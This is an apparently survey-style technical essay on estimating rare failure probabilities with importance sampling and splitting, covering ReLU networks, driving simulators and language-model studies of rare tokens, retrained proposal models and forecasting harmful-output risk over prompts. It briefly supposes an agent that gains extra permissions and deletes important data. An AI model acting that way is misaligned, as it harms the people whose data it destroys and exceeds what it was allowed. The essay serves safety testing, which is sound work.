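*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes what importance sampling estimates when the proposal is poorly aimed and there are too few samples. In its analysis, the number of samples grows exponentially as the failure becomes rarer. If the exponent is too small, the samples either contain no failures or give an estimate close to the probability of a smaller event inside the failure set, which in the example is "$x$ is at least 4". The sample variance can look normal throughout, so a tester who uses it to decide when to stop will stop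 too early. In the example, the proposal would need about $8 \times 10^{15}$ draws to produce an expected one from the left-hand region, whereas plain sampling could estimate the total failure probability to within about 10% with some 2 million.

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that when importance sampling is aimed at the most likely route, the estimator's variance can fall more slowly than that of plain sampling, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. The rare events in their examples can happen by more than one route, and the alternative estimators they proposed give explicit weight to the less likely routes.

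In one of their examples, each term is a normal random variable with mean 1.5 minus an exponential random variable with mean 1. The rare event is that the average of $m$ terms is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. Since the terms have mean 0.5, the high side is much more likely. When $m$ is large, each extra term makes the event about a quarter less likely. But if the proposal is aimed only at the high side, each extra term multiplies the estimator's variance by about 2.4.

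### Finding every region of a trained network

The standard recipe requires all the dominating points, and nobody knows in advance where a trained network's are. In 2020, Bai and colleagues published a way to find them for ReLU networks and for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The method works only if the input follows a normal distribution or a mixture of them.

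The algorithm finds the most likely failing input, removes everything beyond the boundary through that input, and repeats the search on what is left until no failing input remains. Each search is a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Every ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit passes its input through and 0 if it outputs zero. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, and the solver can look for the nearest failure under linear constraints. The numbers of variables and constraints grow in proportion to the number of neurons, but the number of possible settings of the ReLU variables grows exponentially.

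Bai and colleagues proved that the resulting mixture is efficient as the failure threshold $\gamma$ rises. The average squared value of a single weighted sample, divided by the square of the failure probability, grows no faster than a polynomial in $\gamma$. This ratio grows exponentially for plain sampling. The proof requires the same conditions as their result on how fast the failure probability decays, and also assumes that the search has found all the dominating points.

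Bai and colleagues tried the method on data from a gamma-ray telescope, in which ten numbers describe each image. A neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons classified 87% of the test images correctly. They added normally distributed noise to the ten numbers for one correctly classified image and estimated the probability of an error. The search found 217 dominating points for the network and 53 for a forest of ten trees. With 50,000 samples at each noise level, the estimates for both models had narrow 95% intervals.

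Narrow intervals alone prove little, because the one-sided proposal in the earlier example also produced them. They are more credible here because the search continued until it had covered the whole failure set. However, the 217 points were not necessarily 217 comparable ways for the network to fail. Some may have had almost no probability, and many may have belonged to one connected region, as with the polygon.

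### When the most likely region is enough

A year later, Bai and colleagues argued that testers can often leave out the less likely points. The earlier example illustrates their reasoning if the left-hand region starts at −8 instead of −4.2. That region then contains only about 2 in every 100 billion failures, so leaving it out makes no practical difference. But the proposal centred on 4 still has almost 9 million times the variance of plain sampling, so a tester who chose by variance would reject it even though its estimates are nearly always accurate.

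Bai and colleagues therefore proposed a criterion called *probabilistic efficiency*, which ignores the variance and measures how close the estimate is likely to be to the true value. The number of samples $n$ may increase as the failure probability $p$ falls, but only more slowly than any fixed power of $1/p$. An estimator is *strongly* efficient if, for some such choice of $n$, its relative error tends to zero with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. It is *weakly* efficient if the relative error stays below some limit smaller than 100%.

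To see when this happens, split the failure set into a part with probability $p_1$, which the proposal samples well, and a remainder with probability $p_2$. Let $q_2$ be the chance that one draw from the proposal lands in the remainder, and let $V_1$ be the variance of one weighted sample when only the first part counts. If $nq_2$ is less than $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ the relative error is no larger than

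$$\sqrt{\frac{V_1}{n\,p_1^2\,(\varepsilon - n q_2)}} + \frac{p_2}{p}.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second is the share of failures in the remainder, and it does not depend on $n$. In the example with −4.2, this share is 30%.

Bai and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many dominating points and one is more likely than all the others on the exponential scale, a proposal aimed at that point alone is strongly efficient. If several points tie as most likely, a mixture of proposals aimed at the tied points is enough. The proof uses the same limit as the argument that one route takes over, so it has the same weakness at a fixed level of rarity. Because it requires finitely many points, the result also doesn't cover systems in which the number of routes increases as failures become rarer.

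#### Three numerical tests

In Glasserman and Wang's example, the one-sided estimator, despite its exploding variance, gave almost the same answers with 10,000 samples as one that covered both sides. The low side had only 0.8% of the probability at $m = 10$ and about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ of it at $m = 100$.

The second test was a random walk of ten normally distributed steps, which fails if its running total reaches a fixed level at any step. It has ten dominating points, one for each step. At the highest noise level, about 26% of failures lay outside the boundary of the most likely point. A proposal aimed only at that point still gave an estimate of $3.11 \times 10^{-4}$, about 3% below the accurate value of $3.22 \times 10^{-4}$. About 1.3% of its draws landed among the other failures, which was enough to count most of them. A less likely region therefore does little harm to the estimate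 if it is close to the proposal. The left-hand region at −4.2 did harm because it was on the opposite side of the origin.

For the third test, Bai and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, then added Gaussian noise to every pixel of one image that the network classified correctly. Their search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and they stopped it before it was complete. Proposals that used between 1 and 41 of these points gave nearly identical estimates, which also agreed with plain sampling wherever it was feasible.

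This test comes close to measuring how much one route dominates in a trained network. The table groups misclassified inputs by the boundaries they lie beyond. If an input lies beyond several, it is counted under the most likely point.

| Noise per pixel | Probability of error | Share of the most likely point | Share of the second | Share outside the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $1.17 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78% | 11% | 8% |
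| 0.17 | $3.15 \times 10^{-7}$ | 81% | 13% | 4% |

The effective number of routes is about 1.6 in the first row and 1.5 in the second, so one route dominates. But the leading group's share of errors rose by only about two percentage points as errors became 37 times rarer. A repair that removed every error in that group would still leave about a fifth of all errors. The result comes from one image and one small network, with noise applied equally to every pixel.

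Some intervals around the close estimates were also overconfident. At noise levels from 0.18 to 0.20, the usual 95% interval from the single-point proposal contained the true value in only about 88% of repeated experiments. Using 100 points raised this to 93–95%. At 0.17, where errors were rarest, the single-point interval contained the true value 94.9% of the time.

#### Their warning about underestimation

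Bai and colleagues also simulated a version of the random walk that fails if its total goes too far up or down. The two directions are equally likely, and an estimator whose proposal was aimed at only one of them gave about half the correct probability at every noise level. At the lowest level, it gave $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ with a margin of 7%, while the estimator that covered both directions gave $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The one-sided estimator is weakly efficient by their definition because its estimates have the right order of magnitude.

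Bai and colleagues end with a case very close to the worked example, except that the second region starts at −4.04 instead of −4.2. A thousand samples around 4 would almost certainly give an estimate 46% too low. They consider this arguably acceptable for such a small probability, but warn that a tester may be unable to tell whether the remaining points are negligible. Taking more samples would not solve this, since the method relies on $n$ staying moderate. They recommend the method as a complement to the older criteria when finding every point would take too much computation, and call for new diagnostics to detect underestimation.

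### Driving software and other black boxes

A driving simulator models a vehicle interacting with its surroundings over many seconds, so a tester usually cannot describe its failure set with linear constraints. An older approach, *multilevel splitting*, needs only a score for how close each run comes to failure. The tester sets a series of score levels, copies the runs that reach the first one, continues the copies with fresh randomness, and repeats this at each level. If one run in ten reaches the next level at every stage, the probability of reaching the sixth is one in a million. Webb and colleagues applied an adaptive version to image classifiers in 2018.

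Splitting can also miss a route to failure. If the score in the worked example were $x$, the first level would discard every run heading for −4.2. *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting* shows that the levels must match the most likely path to failure. Even then, the method often falls short of the best possible efficiency.

More recent work tries to learn the whole distribution of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) names two obstacles. Failures are rare (the "curse of sparsity"), and a system may fail in several different ways, which makes the full range hard to capture (the "curse of multimodality"). In the study, a car crosses an intersection while another vehicle approaches, and a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learns to produce sequences of sensor errors that cause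 a collision.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses three measures to judge a failure sampler. The *failure rate* is the fraction of the sampler's simulations that end in a collision. *Density* measures how well the simulations match the common types of collision, and *coverage* measures how much of the variety of true failures they include. A sampler that always produced the same collision would have a perfect failure rate but poor coverage. Coverage has a narrower meaning here than in red teaming, because it compares the simulations with a reference set of failures and cannot account for types missing from that set.

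This kind of reference set is hardest to obtain for the systems that matter most. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford, tests a commercial self-driving truck system. A diffusion-based sampler and adaptive stress testing, a search method first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, both found failures efficiently. Plain sampling found none, so there is no independent set of failures to show which types the two methods missed.

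The group summarised the failures with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which examples vary most. They call the resulting patterns "eigenfailures" and measure how similar the failures are by the share of variation these patterns explain. A high share does not establish that there is only one route, because if the failures form two tight clusters, the line between the clusters explains nearly all of the variation. The analysis also describes only the failures that the search found, weighted by how often it found each kind.

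Records of failures in real use don't depend on a particular search method. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) automatically groups failures of robots and vehicles by their apparent causes. It argues that simulation and controlled testing leave many types of failure undetected until deployment. Deployment logs will also miss any type that has not yet occurred.

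### How far a missed route can bias the total

If a proposal never reaches routes that account for a share $m$ of the failure probability, the estimate converges to $(1 - m)$ times the true value. The table gives the error for normally distributed inputs when the missed regions do not overlap and are too far from the proposal for any sample to reach them.

| Region the proposal covers | Regions it misses | True probability divided by estimate |
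|---|---|---|
| Distance 4 | One at 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Distance 4 | One at 4 | 2 |
| Distance 4 | Ten at 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Distance 4 | 216 at 4 | 217 |
| Distance 6 | One at 4 | 32,000 |

Missing one region that is no more likely than the one covered can at most halve the estimate. That error is tolerable for many purposes, and it supports the view that a few likely points are enough to get the order of magnitude right. Missing $M$ such regions can make the estimate up to $M + 1$ times too low. The error has no such limit if the search misses the most likely region. Bai and colleagues' algorithm for ReLU networks avoids this problem by finding the most likely point first. A search of a black-box simulator generally cannot guarantee finding that point.

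A tester can check for a missed region by making failures more common and then looking for them with plain sampling. In the worked example, doubling the spread of the input would produce about 41 failures in 1,000 draws, about 18 of them on the left. The tester would find the second region immediately, but it would account for 44% of failures, compared with 30% at the original spread.

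## Language-model experiments with measurable rare outputs

Nobody knows where a language model's failure regions are, so testers usually can't check their estimates of how likely a failure is. Several groups have therefore studied rare outputs, such as one unusual token, whose probability they can measure in a second way. Most of these outputs are harmless, but the second measurement lets researchers detect wrong estimates and, in a few cases, see how many routes lead to the output.

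### A rare token as the top choice

Wu and Hilton studied three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn random tokens from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters and fragments of Spanish and Python code. They wanted to estimate how often a model would give a particular target token its highest score. To get reference values, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and limited every estimation method to $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually never produce the target token.

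Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token and use them for importance sampling. The first keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the target's score changes as the input changes, to estimate how much each token $v$ at each position $i$ adds to that score on average. Call this amount $s_i(v)$, and let $p_i(v)$ be the token's normal probability. The proposal draws $v$ at position $i$ with a probability proportional to

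$$p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T},$$

where a lower $T$ favours the helpful tokens more strongly.

The second method tilts the distribution over whole inputs. It aims to draw each input $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's score on that input. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method uses a random walk. Each step proposes replacing one token, then uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to accept or reject the change so that, in the long run, the walk visits inputs in the right proportions.

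The two methods can differ greatly when there are many routes. Wu and Hilton mention that a model might give the target a high score only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tokens, and so 1,000 equally likely matching pairs. A proposal that draws each token independently can concentrate on the same ten tokens at both positions. A tenth of its draws will then match, but it will miss 99% of the failures. If it spreads out evenly to cover every pair, only one draw in 1,000 will match, which is no better than plain sampling. The random walk can favour matching pairs in general, but it changes one token at a time, so it has to pass through a pair that does not match to get from one matching pair to another.

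The independent-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The random walk also did better on hexadecimal strings, and the independent-token method did better on Spanish fragments. Where the independent-token method works well, most of the failure probability probably lies in inputs that contain the same failure-promoting tokens, which count as one route if inputs are grouped by shared tokens. This is an inference from which method did better, because the experiments did not measure each route's share of the failure probability.

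A third method doesn't need an input that produces the target token. A transformer reduces its input to a list of numbers, the final *activation*, and computes each token's score as a weighted sum of them. The method records the activations of many ordinary inputs and splits each into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every part along that direction with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how often the target token scores highest. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

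The chosen direction points to the nearest activation at which the target token has the highest score, with distance measured relative to the spread of ordinary activations. In large-deviations theory, this activation is called the dominating point. The target's score must be higher than every other token's, and each of those comparisons gives a flat boundary in the space of activations. The region that meets all these conditions is convex, meaning that it has no dents, so all of it lies beyond a single flat boundary through its nearest point. If activations were normally distributed, the region would therefore have only one dominating point. Thousands of inputs with nothing in common as texts could then form one route when grouped by final activation.

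In Wu and Hilton's tests, both search methods beat recombination, and recombination beat fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The bell-curve fit did barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

### When the search finds nothing

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and got a different ranking. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input that produced the target, so they estimated its probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting the curve requires the reference probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates instead. They also fixed a bug in the recombination code, which had wrongly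 treated some acceptable activations as violating the constraints. With both changes, recombination beat both search methods on the hexadecimal strings and on two kinds of program text, at all three model sizes.

Their own method applies multilevel splitting, which engineers use on driving simulators, to activations. Activations vary continuously, so the method can change one slightly, whereas changing a single token can alter an input completely. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by the target's margin over the highest-scoring alternative. In each round, it keeps the highest-scoring 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below that round's cutoff.

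The random steps follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, which keeps the copies close to what the model would compute. A heavy-tailed distribution worked better here than a normal one, whose error score in tuning was typically about five times as high. This result weakens the argument for a single dominating point, which assumed normally distributed activations. The method can also reach activations that no text would produce, and it would then count a route that does not exist.

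Parulekar and Liu found that recombination tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates lay closer to the reference values on average but scattered more widely, with some very low estimates on hexadecimal strings. Which method is better depends on how much an underestimate should cost. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

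$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 on this scale, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Parulekar and Liu use a more general loss,

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

with a weight that makes errors on rare and common tokens comparable. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the earlier formula, and a small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the cost of a zero finite. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. Splitting then came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, recombination won, because its overestimates protected it from the heavier penalty.

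Missing a route always lowers an estimate, so a tester who worries about missed routes has reason to prefer the heavier penalty. But recombination did not do better because it found more routes. Its upward bias would protect it in the same way if it had missed some.

The reference values also have sampling error. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion samples contain about four examples of the target token, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. For the rarest tokens, if an estimate is 40% below the reference, the estimation method might have missed a route, or the reference might be too high.

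### Stories that are hard to read

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied complete passages of text. Their model, TinyStories-8M, has a few million parameters and learned from simple children's stories. They gave it the opening of a tale about a rhinoceros and let it write 100 more tokens. They then measured how hard the result was to read with the automated readability index, which is

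$$4.71 \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43.$$

A value of 1 suits a child of five or six, and 14 suits a university student. A very high value is a mild failure for a model that should write for children.

To reach the extreme values, Dorman and colleagues tilted the model's distribution as in Cramér's theorem. If $p(y)$ is the model's original probability of a completion $y$ and $\phi(y)$ is its readability index, the tilted probability is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{\lambda \phi(y)}$, and a larger $\lambda$ favours harder text. They sampled from it with a random walk that cuts the current completion at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. The walk always accepts a rewrite that is harder to read, and accepts one that lowers the index by $d$ with probability $e^{-\lambda d}$. By combining walks at many values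 of $\lambda$, they estimated probabilities far too small to measure with about 4 million plain samples, while generating roughly the same number of tokens.

Many of the most extreme completions followed one pattern, prolonged repetition. In one, a character's name turns into "ru" repeated dozens of times. Such a string contains no spaces or full stops, so the index treats it as one very long word. The model also gave these repetitive completions high probability, although in most of the samples harder text was slightly less probable.

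A loop can be this probable because most of its improbability comes from starting. If each further repeat has a probability of 0.95, a loop of 50 repeats has a probability of about 8% once it has begun. Fifty ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about $7 \times 10^{-27}$. But there are vastly more ordinary passages than loops, so comparing the probabilities of individual texts does not show which kind is more common among hard-to-read stories.

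The tilted samples could in principle answer this question. Tilting multiplies the probability of all completions with the same index by the same factor, so it leaves the mix of patterns at each index unchanged. If the random walks had run long enough, the share of repetitive completions among samples with an index of 14, for example, would match the original model's share at that index.

But Dorman and colleagues report that strongly tilted walks often got stuck in highly repetitive states. From there, nearly every rewrite makes the text easier to read, so the walk rejects it. A stuck walk keeps returning the same pattern whether that pattern accounts for 99% of the probability or 10%. For their probability estimates, they discarded values of $\lambda$ at which separate walks disagreed about the index. Walks stuck in different loops can still agree on the index, so this check does not show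 whether they explored other kinds of text. Doubling the length of the walks also changed some of the estimates for the most extreme values by nearly their full size.

The experiment therefore shows that repetition is one fairly probable way for this model to become unreadable. It may well be the dominant way, but the experiment does not measure what share of unreadable outputs involve repetition. The result also comes from a very small model, one prompt and a score that happens to reward missing spaces. A score that counted insults could lead to quite different patterns.

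### Many paths to the same word

Yang and colleagues built a larger set of tests, with 319 rare events in the outputs of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model about 20 times as large. In most tests, the event is a given token appearing anywhere in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. In a smaller group, the event is three tokens appearing together, or text that a simple word-counting classifier rates as profane.

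They could measure the single-token events very accurately because a language model computes a probability for every token at every step, including the tokens it does not choose. For a story $y$ of length $L$ and a target token $v$, they add up

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Pr(v \mid \text{first } \ell - 1 \text{ tokens of } y),$$

stopping once $v$ has appeared. The average of this sum over ordinary stories is exactly the probability that $v$ appears. Every story contributes to the average, even if the token never turns up. With about a million stories, the relative standard error for an event of probability $4 \times 10^{-9}$ was 0.74%. Simply counting appearances would take more than 10 billion stories to get within 10%.

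These reference values also show how the probability of a rare event is spread across the positions where it can first occur. The odd token "RandomRedditor" appears in GPT-2's stories with probability $1.41 \times 10^{-9}$ within 10 tokens, $3.42 \times 10^{-9}$ within 30 and $5.42 \times 10^{-9}$ within 50. Among the 50-token stories that contain it, it first appears in positions 1 to 10 in about 26%, positions 11 to 30 in 37%, and positions 31 to 50 in 37%. After the first ten tokens, each further position adds about $10^{-10}$. No position dominates, even though the token appears in only about one in 200 million stories. Grouping the stories by cause might still give a single route, if the model simply gives this token a tiny probability at every step.

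The three-token events allow a similar comparison. Yang and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 uses three given tokens within ten tokens in any order, and how often it uses them in one particular order, with gaps allowed.

| Tokens, in the particular order | Probability in any order | Probability in this order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | $6.57 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.59 \times 10^{-3}$ | 39% |
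| the, was, people | $5.05 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.03 \times 10^{-4}$ | 20% |
| a, the, king | $1.98 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.02 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15% |
| the, was, village | $8.06 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.75 \times 10^{-6}$ | 7% |
| the, was, connect | $3.72 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 34% |

The word order in the table always accounts for less than half of the probability. For "the", "was" and "village" it accounts for only 7%, presumably because "the village was" is a more natural way to begin a story. "The village was" could well be the dominant order. A proposal that covered only the order in the table would give an estimate about 14 times too low.

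### Collapse onto a few paths

Yang and colleagues make a rare event common by retraining a copy of the model and using it as the proposal, a method they call Iterative Unalignment. The copy writes a batch of stories, and training then adjusts its weights so that the target token becomes more probable at each step. The main danger is that training can favour whichever paths are easiest to strengthen. The copy then takes the other paths less often, so the next batch contains fewer examples of them, and the proposal may collapse onto a few paths.

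The variance of the estimate separates this danger from plain scarcity. Let $P$ be the true probability of the event, $r$ its probability under the proposal, and $N$ the number of samples. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{P^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{y} \frac{p_E(y)^2}{q_E(y)} - 1.$$

Here $p_E$ and $q_E$ are the original model's and the proposal's distributions over outputs that show the event. The first term in the brackets is large when the proposal rarely produces the event. The second is large when the proposal's mix of paths to the event is very different from the original model's, and zero when the two mixes are the same.

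Suppose an event can happen by two equally likely paths, A and B. The proposal produces the event half the time, but 999 out of 1,000 of those occurrences take path A. Within each path, it preserves the original proportions. The first term is then 1, and the second is about 500. A batch of 128 samples has a 94% chance of containing no example of B, and the estimate from a batch without B will be close to half of the true probability.

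Testers often judge an importance-sampling estimate by its *effective sample size*, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. As a fraction of the $n$ samples that show the event, it is

$$\frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_n)^2}{n\,(w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2)}.$$

The fraction is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to $1/n$ if one weight outweighs the rest. In the example, every sample from path A has the same weight, so a batch without B gives a fraction of 1. With unlimited samples, the fraction would be $1/(1+\chi^2)$, or about 0.4%. The formula uses only the weights of the samples drawn, so a missed path doesn't affect the result. Yang and colleagues point out that $\chi^2$ can be arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high. Testers can rely on a low value as a warning, but a high value doesn't show that the proposal has covered every route.

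They therefore use the effective sample size only to adjust a penalty during training. At each step of each story, the penalty is

$$\sum_u q(u)\,\ln\frac{q(u)}{p(u)},$$

where $u$ runs over all possible next tokens, and $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities in the original model and the retrained copy. It grows when the copy puts far more probability on a token than the original did. Those are the tokens that the copy will produce often, so overuse shows up in its own stories. The $\chi^2$ term depends mostly on paths that the copy hardly ever takes, so a batch of ordinary size usually underestimates it. If the effective sample size falls below a target, the penalty becomes stronger, and if it rises above the target, the penalty relaxes.

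The proposal collapsed and gave severe underestimates when the fixed penalty was too weak, and it produced too few examples of the event when the penalty was too strong. Other methods that Yang and colleagues tried also collapsed. Training the copy to imitate its highest-scoring stories concentrated it on those stories. A method that repeatedly copies promising openings ended up with only a few of them, and on ten rare tokens it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling.

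One small experiment comes close to deliberately creating a missed route. The researchers trained a proposal to produce the token "connect", then used it to estimate events that other tokens could also satisfy. The error was lowest when only "connect" could produce the event, and it grew when they allowed alternatives. The penalty cannot correct this kind of error because it cannot find a route that the training ignores.

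### How large the gains are

For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token GPT-2 stories, the retrained proposal needed about 1,100 samples on average for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the proposal takes far more computation than drawing 1,100 samples, but when Yang and colleagues include that computation, the average gain over plain sampling for events in this range is still more than 800-fold at each of the three story lengths. Across all 80 single-token settings below $10^{-7}$, which include the rarest events and Gemma-2, the median gain is 5,670-fold.

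The gains are smaller when an event needs several tokens. With training included, the largest gain was 35-fold for three tokens in a fixed order and 11-fold for three tokens in any order. For the more common combinations, including training turned the gain into a loss. The any-order events happen more often than the fixed-order ones but needed more samples. For "the", "was" and "connect", the any-order event needed 4,096 samples and the fixed-order event needed 1,152. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the extra orders the proposal has to cover, though the two kinds of event also used different training signals.

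Requiring an estimate to be accurate within a factor of ten is a weak test for missed routes, because an estimate that misses 89% of the probability still passes. Even the strictest requirement in the published comparisons allows an error of about a factor of three, so a proposal could miss two thirds of the probability and pass. The gains show that the method finds the right order of magnitude with little compute, but not that it finds every large route. Comparing the average of many estimates with the reference value is a better test of coverage. In one such comparison, on a profanity event, the average was 98% of the reference value, so the proposal had probably missed little of that event's probability.

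Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' tilted random walks on five single-token events, allowing 38% more compute than their own method used.

| Token | Reference probability | Retrained proposal | Tilted random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | $6.16 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.19 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.00 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| atten | $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.48 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.40 \times 10^{-6}$ |
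| iminary | $1.78 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.42 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| sembly | $1.18 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.35 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | $1.44 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.29 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

The random walks did about as well on the two most common tokens but never produced the other three. Yang and colleagues explain that the walks missed those three because they move by rewriting the end of a story, which can fail to reach isolated parts of the failure set. They also note that walks can pass the usual convergence check without ever producing the event.

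A simpler explanation for the zeros may be that the tilt was too weak. It made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary stories, and "atten" about 6 times. If it also made "iminary" and "sembly" 6 times as common, the test's 128,000 stories would contain, on average, between one and two examples of "iminary" and about 0.1 examples of "sembly". Yang and colleagues used the same ten tilt strengths for every token, without tuning them. A stronger tilt might have reached the rarer tokens, or it might have got stuck, as the readability walks did.

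### From tokens to harmful behaviour

A language model computes a probability for the token "village" at every step, but it doesn't compute one for "this answer will help someone make a poison". A harmful answer can take countless forms, and a person or a second model has to judge each one. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If the true rate of harmful answers is one in a billion, only about one flagged answer in 100,000 is really harmful, so even a perfect estimate of the flag rate would mostly measure the judge's mistakes.

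Testers sometimes look for keywords instead of judging whether an answer is harmful, as Jones and colleagues did in their work on forecasting rare behaviour. Keywords are much easier to measure, but a refusal can name a dangerous chemical and a harmful answer can avoid naming it, so the routes to the keyword are not the same as the routes to the harm.

The training signal is also harder to choose. For a single token, the obvious signal is the token's probability. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training the proposal to issue delete commands, since the failure cannot happen without one. Some runs will delete nothing important, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate. A signal that is too narrow is worse. If the failure is any loss of important data, an agent can also cause it by overwriting a file, and a proposal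 trained only on delete commands may never do that. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations towards harmful answers and need examples of such answers first, so their proposal may favour the routes in those examples.

The token experiments also don't test the effects of safety training. GPT-2 and the small transformers were never trained to refuse requests, and the single-token events in Gemma-2 had nothing to do with refusal. Developers train a model against the failures they find, and they tend to find the most probable ones first. This could remove a dominant route and leave many smaller ones, or it could leave a single weakness that the training didn't address. The experiments don't show which outcome is more common.

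## How the risk of harmful output is spread over prompts

A tester can ask a safety-trained model the same question thousands of times. The fraction of harmful answers estimates the prompt's elicitation probability $e(x)$, the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer. Comparing $e(x)$ across prompts shows whether the risk comes from a few of them or from nearly all.

Jones and colleagues measure the risk of a deployment that receives $n$ prompts, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, in three ways:

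- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ prompts.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 50%. It counts only prompts that fail routinely.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

$$1 - \big(1 - e(x_1)\big)\big(1 - e(x_2)\big)\cdots\big(1 - e(x_n)\big).$$

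Two deployments can have the same aggregate risk but spread it differently over prompts. If each of a million prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63% and the worst-query risk is $10^{-6}$. If one prompt has an elicitation probability of 63% and the others never fail, the aggregate risk is also 63%, but a developer can remove all of it by fixing that one prompt.

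### From ten scores to a straight line

A test of $m$ prompts provides little direct evidence about a deployment of $n$ prompts when $n$ is much larger. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a fair estimate of $Q(100)$, but it should contain no prompt with an elicitation probability as high as $Q(100{,}000)$, so Jones and colleagues estimate that value by extrapolation.

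They first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln e),$$

which is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. They then assume that among high scores, the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, falls exponentially:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

To find $a$ and $b$, they take the ten highest scores in the test. About $i/m$ of all prompts should score above the $i$-th highest, which gives ten points, and they fit a straight line through these by least squares. By definition, one prompt in $n$ scores above $Q_\psi(n)$, the score that corresponds to $Q(n)$. Putting $S = 1/n$ into the line and solving gives

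$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The forecast is therefore a straight line in $\ln n$. Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a},$$

so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose the test puts $Q(100)$ at $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ at $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the line continues at that pace:

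| Prompts, $n$ | $Q(n)$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

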